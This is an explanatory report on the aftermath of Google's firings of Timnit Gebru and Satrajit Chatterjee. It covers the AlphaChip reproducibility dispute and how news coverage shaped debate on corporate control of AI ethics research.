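The comparison therefore works for Google's control over publication, but much less well for bias or hiring. Chatterjee's case arguably makes the wider problem look worse, because it suggests that a company may have trouble with internal criticism even on technical questions that experiments could settle.

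### The lawsuit and the scientific dispute since 2022

Google tried to have Chatterjee's lawsuit dismissed, calling it "a disagreement between scientists over the better way to design computer chips". Judge Frederick Chung tentatively rejected that argument in July 2023, according to Bloomberg, because an internal disagreement can also involve a report of unlawful conduct. Google had earlier won dismissal of other claims. California law protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation, so Chatterjee could win even if the chip-design paper was sound. The account on Kris Yotam's wiki, which runs to early 2026, confirms that the court denied Google's motion and mentions no trial or settlement.

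Meanwhile, scientists outside Google were testing the method. Andrew Kahng of the University of California, San Diego, had reviewed the paper for Nature and written an admiring commentary that called the results seemingly "magical". When he and his colleagues tried to reproduce them, they had to rebuild parts of the system because Google had withheld some details. The Register (2023) reported that their version did worse than human designers using standard tools. They also learned that Google had used commercial software to create a starting arrangement of the components, so that older software might be partly responsible for the quality of a good layout.

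On September 20, 2023, Nature added a note warning that the paper's performance claims were in question and that its editors were investigating. Nature retracted Kahng's commentary the next day because he had changed his assessment, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023). Google stood by the research.

A year later Nature removed the warning without explanation and published an addendum in which the authors disclosed the starting positions and named the system AlphaChip. The paper remains published. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean have said that Nature found the fraud allegations to be without merit, though according to Kris Yotam's wiki, no independent source supports this.

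Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, published a long critique in October 2024, accusing the Google researchers of selective reporting and unfair comparisons. In their reply, *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) pointed out that Markov had relied partly on an unpublished paper without disclosing that he was one of its authors. He had also joined Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software, that year. The Association for Computing Machinery, which published the critique, has since attached an expression of concern to it and is investigating his disclosures.

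The authors' technical objections were to the San Diego tests. They said Kahng's group had skipped pre-training, the stage in which the system learns from earlier chips, and had stopped the main training too early. The group had also used a twentieth as many of the programs that generate practice layouts, and had tested on outdated designs. These were serious objections, because a learning system will do badly if it hasn't had the chance to learn.

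Kahng's group answered most of them with new experiments. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), which the group expanded for a journal in 2025, includes tests of the trained model that Google released in August 2024. The group also doubled the number of training rounds and raised the number of practice programs from 26 to 256. It again concluded that Google's method did not consistently beat older ones and usually needed far more computing power. On one design, none of the five pre-training attempts settled on a solution.

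This is better evidence than either side had in 2022, and it favors Chatterjee on the science. Google's use of AlphaChip in its own processors shows that the layouts work, but it can't show that another method would have done worse. According to Kris Yotam's wiki, no independent team has confirmed the original results in a peer-reviewed publication.

In December 2024 James Larus, the editor of the magazine that had published Markov's critique, invited Dean and his co-authors to submit their technical response for peer review. Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded a company called Ricursive. The Verge's *Does Google even want to win at AI?* reported in August 2026 that Dean is also leaving Google to form a startup.

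## How the reporting was used in the debate on corporate AI ethics

Much of what followed Gebru's exit would probably have happened without newspaper coverage. She announced it herself on Twitter, and colleagues were signing an open letter in her support within two days. The Google employees who founded the Alphabet Workers Union in January 2021 cited her dismissal as one reason, according to VentureBeat.

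Press coverage mainly affected people outside Google, such as members of Congress and academics, who needed journalists to tell them what the emails and the paper contained. Wakabayashi's articles were a small part of that coverage, and their influence can be traced only where someone cited them, repeated a quotation from them or credited them with the news.

### Who published what first

| Date | News | Who made it public first |
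|---|---|---|
| December 2, 2020 | Gebru's exit | Gebru, on Twitter |
| December 3, 2020 | Full text of her email to the mailing list | Platformer |
| December 9, 2020 | Pichai's apology | Axios |
| December 16, 2020 | The Ethical AI team's demands to Pichai | Bloomberg |
| April 6, 2021 | Samy Bengio's resignation | Bloomberg |
| May 2, 2022 | Satrajit Chatterjee's firing | The Times |

Wakabayashi contributed to only the last of these. In his 2020 Columbia Journalism Review column, *Google silences and then fires a Black artificial-intelligence expert*, Mathew Ingram cited Platformer and Axios for the two emails. A CNN story carried by CTV News cited Bloomberg for the team's demands.

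Metz and Wakabayashi reported on Gebru quickly, but so did many others. Dice (2020) named The Verge and OneZero alongside the Times as early outlets, and the Los Angeles Times interviewed her the same day. A Google News page on the story lists at least seven other articles. Some outlets relied on the Times. Silicon Republic, for example, noted that the Times had seen Gebru's email and quoted the same lines.

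Chatterjee's case was different because the Times report was at first the only source other outlets had. Engadget's *Google fires another AI researcher who reportedly challenged findings (updated)* credited the Times with the news and followed its account closely, including the committee's rejection of the reply and the plan to approach the board. Google referred both Engadget and Android Police to Wakabayashi's summary on Twitter instead of giving them a further statement.

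This gave Wakabayashi and Metz a good deal of control over the first version of the story. Engadget, like them, presented Chatterjee's firing as one in a series that began with Gebru's. They had not mentioned Google's written warning to Chatterjee for accusing colleagues of fraud, so Engadget did not mention it either.

### Quotations and citations

Julien Cornebise, an honorary associate professor at University College London who had worked at DeepMind, told Metz and Wakabayashi for their 2020 article that some large technology companies support ethics efforts only "as long as their positive P.R. impact outweighs the extra scrutiny they bring". Ingram repeated the remark a week later without mentioning the Times.

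More than four years later, *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025) also cited the reporting. It argued for AI models built from material that people contribute willingly, much as volunteers write Wikipedia, and used OpenAI and Google as case studies of companies putting profit ahead of public benefit. In the Google case, it cited Metz and Wakabayashi for three things: the demand to retract Gebru's paper or remove names from it, Gebru's description of her exit as a firing, and Cornebise's remark. It cited Gebru's paper directly for its arguments and The Guardian for Mitchell's firing.

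Feldman and colleagues relied on a first-day report, although Simonite's much fuller account had been available since 2021. They therefore missed that Gebru offered to take her own name off the paper, and that Google also objected to her message to the mailing list. Without these details, the dispute looks simpler than it was. Feldman and colleagues also relied too heavily on Cornebise, who was giving an informed opinion about the industry and had no special knowledge of why Google objected to this paper.

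Volunteer encyclopedia editors have done better in Gebru's online entry. It cites the Times article four times, including for Google's demand and Dean's objections, but uses Wired's account to add what the Times left out.

Other scholars did not cite the Times. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues opened *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) with Gebru's dismissal, citing Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review. They also quoted Zoubin Ghahramani's observation that regulation of technology is "often led by the people who control the technology". A year later Ghahramani, by then a Google vice president, defended the company's refusal to publish Chatterjee's reply.

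In 2018, Wakabayashi and Katie Benner revealed that Google had given Andy Rubin $90 million. Their article was not about AI, but it may have contributed as much to the argument over Gebru as Wakabayashi's reporting on the Ethical AI team. Ingram quoted Julia Carrie Wong, a Guardian reporter, who contrasted the payment with Google's treatment of Gebru. Anyone who made that comparison was relying, knowingly or not, on the 2018 article.

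### Lawmakers, employees and shareholders

On December 16, 2020, nine members of Congress, led by Representative Yvette Clarke and Senator Ron Wyden, wrote to Pichai about Gebru's exit. They asked about bias in large language models, corporate influence over AI research and Google's lack of diversity. *Continued repercussions from Google's firing of Dr. Timnit Gebru*, in the employee newsletter alphabetworkers, relayed MIT Technology Review's report that the lawmakers had cited the magazine's coverage. This documented link between journalism and Congress involves MIT Technology Review rather than the Times. Hao's article for the magazine had described the language-model paper in detail, which made it more useful to anyone asking about the technology.

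In June 2021, five Democratic senators asked Alphabet for a racial equity audit, an examination of whether its products and workplace treat racial groups fairly. The Hill's *Senate Democrats urge Google to conduct racial equity audit* covered their letter and described the dispute over Gebru, including Google's position that she had resigned. Representatives Yvette D. Clarke and Jan Schakowsky and eight colleagues followed with a letter of their own. Clarke's office said that algorithms too often reflect the biases of programmers or of the data used to train them.

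The Nathan Cummings Foundation, an Alphabet shareholder, filed a proposal for a similar audit in November 2021. The foundation also wanted to know whether Google had retaliated against minority employees who complained of discrimination, and cited Gebru's firing, her calls for more diverse hiring and her research on bias.

The senators and the foundation treated the affair largely as a matter of race and employment, as Metz and Wakabayashi had. But Gebru had done the same in her email to the mailing list, which Platformer had published, so the resemblance is only weak evidence that the Times influenced them.

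Google employees made a more specific demand, asking state and national lawmakers to strengthen whistleblower protections for AI researchers. They also wanted academic conferences to refuse papers edited by corporate lawyers and to turn down sponsorship from companies that retaliate against ethics researchers. They cited a VentureBeat article, published two weeks after Gebru's exit, on how the affair might change whistleblower law and encourage unions. That article contributed fairly directly to a political demand, but again it was not from the Times.

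### What the Times emphasized

Metz and Wakabayashi described the language-model paper in two paragraphs, and the only flaw they mentioned was bias. They gave more space to minority hiring, Google's conflicts with its staff and the treatment of Black employees in Silicon Valley, including an exodus from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. They did not mention the paper's claims about carbon emissions or its argument that large models draw effort away from other research.

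This was a reasonable choice on the first day, since Gebru had tweeted that Google fired her over the email. But it made it hard for readers to judge whether Google had a scientific reason to object. Fortune (2020) was more helpful six days later, covering the emissions and the difficulty of auditing such large models.

Later accounts have tended to leave out the email about hiring and give only the paper as the reason for Gebru's firing. In August 2026, Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* introduced her as someone Google had fired for writing a paper about the financial and environmental costs of language models and their tendency to promote racism. Gebru still gives both causes in her social media profile, where she links to Wired's account. The paper probably came to seem more important than the email once language models were widely used.

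### Whether companies can study their own harms

Critics used the affair to argue more generally that a company that employs AI researchers decides what they may publish, and that some of their findings will threaten products that earn it money. Its managers therefore have a motive to block or soften those findings, and researchers who expect this may avoid the subject. The public then sees only some of the evidence, without knowing what is missing.

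The Ethical AI team made part of this argument itself. In a report carried by the radio station WCLK (2020), NPR quoted the team's worry that Google's "short-term interests and immediate revenue agendas" could obstruct research on sensitive subjects. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), Gebru's position had made Google's commitment to ethics credible to many people. Schwab (2021) stated the argument's conclusion in her headline, *Timnit Gebru’s ouster shows how Big Tech dominates AI ethics*.

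Google based its answer on Dean's complaints that a single paper, which outside reviewers accepted, omitted research and was submitted late. *Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society* (2021) offers another reading, in which Dean and Kacholia objected to a "decolonial perspective", meaning attention to who holds power over the technology, and wanted more on technical ways to reduce bias. This reading goes beyond what Dean wrote. If it is right, the dispute was an ordinary scholarly disagreement, and managers with a product to protect were the wrong people to settle it.

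Skeptics also questioned the paper's substance. Mind Matters' *Google’s Leading AI Ethics Researcher Fired, Amid Controversy* (2020) asked what the carbon figures should be compared with, given how useful Google's search engine is. The question is fair, since the emissions of one round-trip flight are tiny for a model that helps answer searches around the world. But Gebru and her co-authors also asked who benefits and who is harmed, which can't be answered by showing that the total benefit outweighs the total harm.

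A better defense of Google is that employers may review research published under their name. They have trade secrets and customers' data to protect, and nobody expects a drug company to let its chemists publish whatever they like. Google also failed to suppress the language-model paper, which Bender was free to publish from her university. But anyone who accepts this defense has to grant much of what the critics want. If a company may hold back papers for business reasons, readers should treat the ones it releases as the company's account of itself, and somebody else has to do the independent work. The language-model paper was also published partly because it had authors outside Google, and a paper written entirely by employees might never have appeared.

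Generalizing from one company is also risky. Microsoft let Gebru publish a study critical of the company's own facial-analysis software. According to NPR, that research helped persuade IBM, Amazon and Microsoft to stop selling facial recognition to the police. So corporate researchers can sometimes publish damaging findings and have them taken seriously.

Broader studies avoid relying on a single case, but they measure something different. Jurowetzki and colleagues collected 786,118 AI papers from 2000 to 2020 and tracked researchers' careers through the employers listed on them. They found a growing net movement from universities to companies, especially among deep-learning researchers and the most cited researchers. They also compared researchers who moved with similar ones who stayed. The movers' citations rose at first, but this advantage shrank with time in industry. They concluded that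 governments should strengthen public research, because otherwise too few skilled people will be left to check what companies do.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), which covers about 49,800 papers, reports that work funded by large technology companies has become less common at the top AI conferences, but its influence on citations keeps growing, and it increasingly cites other industry-funded work. These figures show that companies have a lot of influence over the field, but not whether they suppress unwelcome results, because suppressed results would not appear in a database of published papers.

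*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes what may be a more basic problem. Technology companies generate and control the data that scientists need to study their products, and they also fund much of the research. Independence from the company's payroll would therefore solve only part of the problem, because an outside scientist with a secure job and public money still has to ask for access to the data. Gebru's team had to ask even inside Google when it wanted to work with Waymo's data.

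*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) compares the AI industry's position with that of tobacco companies, which funded health research and used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. One of its examples is an AI policy article with 17 authors, five of whom, including Meta's vice president of AI research, did not disclose their company ties. The comparison is a useful warning about conflicts of interest, but the tobacco companies' conduct is not evidence of what AI companies have done, and an undisclosed affiliation does not make an argument wrong.

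Google's treatment of Gebru shows that managers could tell researchers to retract a critical paper or take their names off it, and that the researchers had no independent appeal. How often this happens, at Google or elsewhere, is unknown. The critics therefore have a strong case against relying only on companies' research into their own products, but a much weaker case that none of it can be trusted.

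### The case in 2026

The question of where to put such researchers came up at Google again in 2026. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported that the company was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs division. Critics feared that the team would lose access to technical work and some of its independence. Their fear is understandable, since a public affairs division exists to protect a company's reputation, but a reorganization alone doesn't show that anyone has blocked research.

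On December 2, 2021, a year to the day after she announced her exit from Google, Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute as an alternative that works outside the large companies. In *Timnit Gebru*, Satyanarayana (2026) asked her what American science should change. Gebru answered that its incentives should not come from corporations or the military, and that "the funding needs to come from a different place". She pointed to Te Hiku Media, a small New Zealand company that makes language-revitalization tools and built its own computing cluster instead of renting from Google or Amazon. She also advised young scientists not to settle for answers from the media.

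On September 30, 2026, Gebru won one of that year's four Right Livelihood Awards. ABC News' *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026) reported that the Stockholm foundation had chosen from 200 nominations in 72 countries. In its *2026 Announcement* (2026), the foundation honored her for "challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence" and for her work on technology rooted in justice and human agency. The citation does not mention Google.
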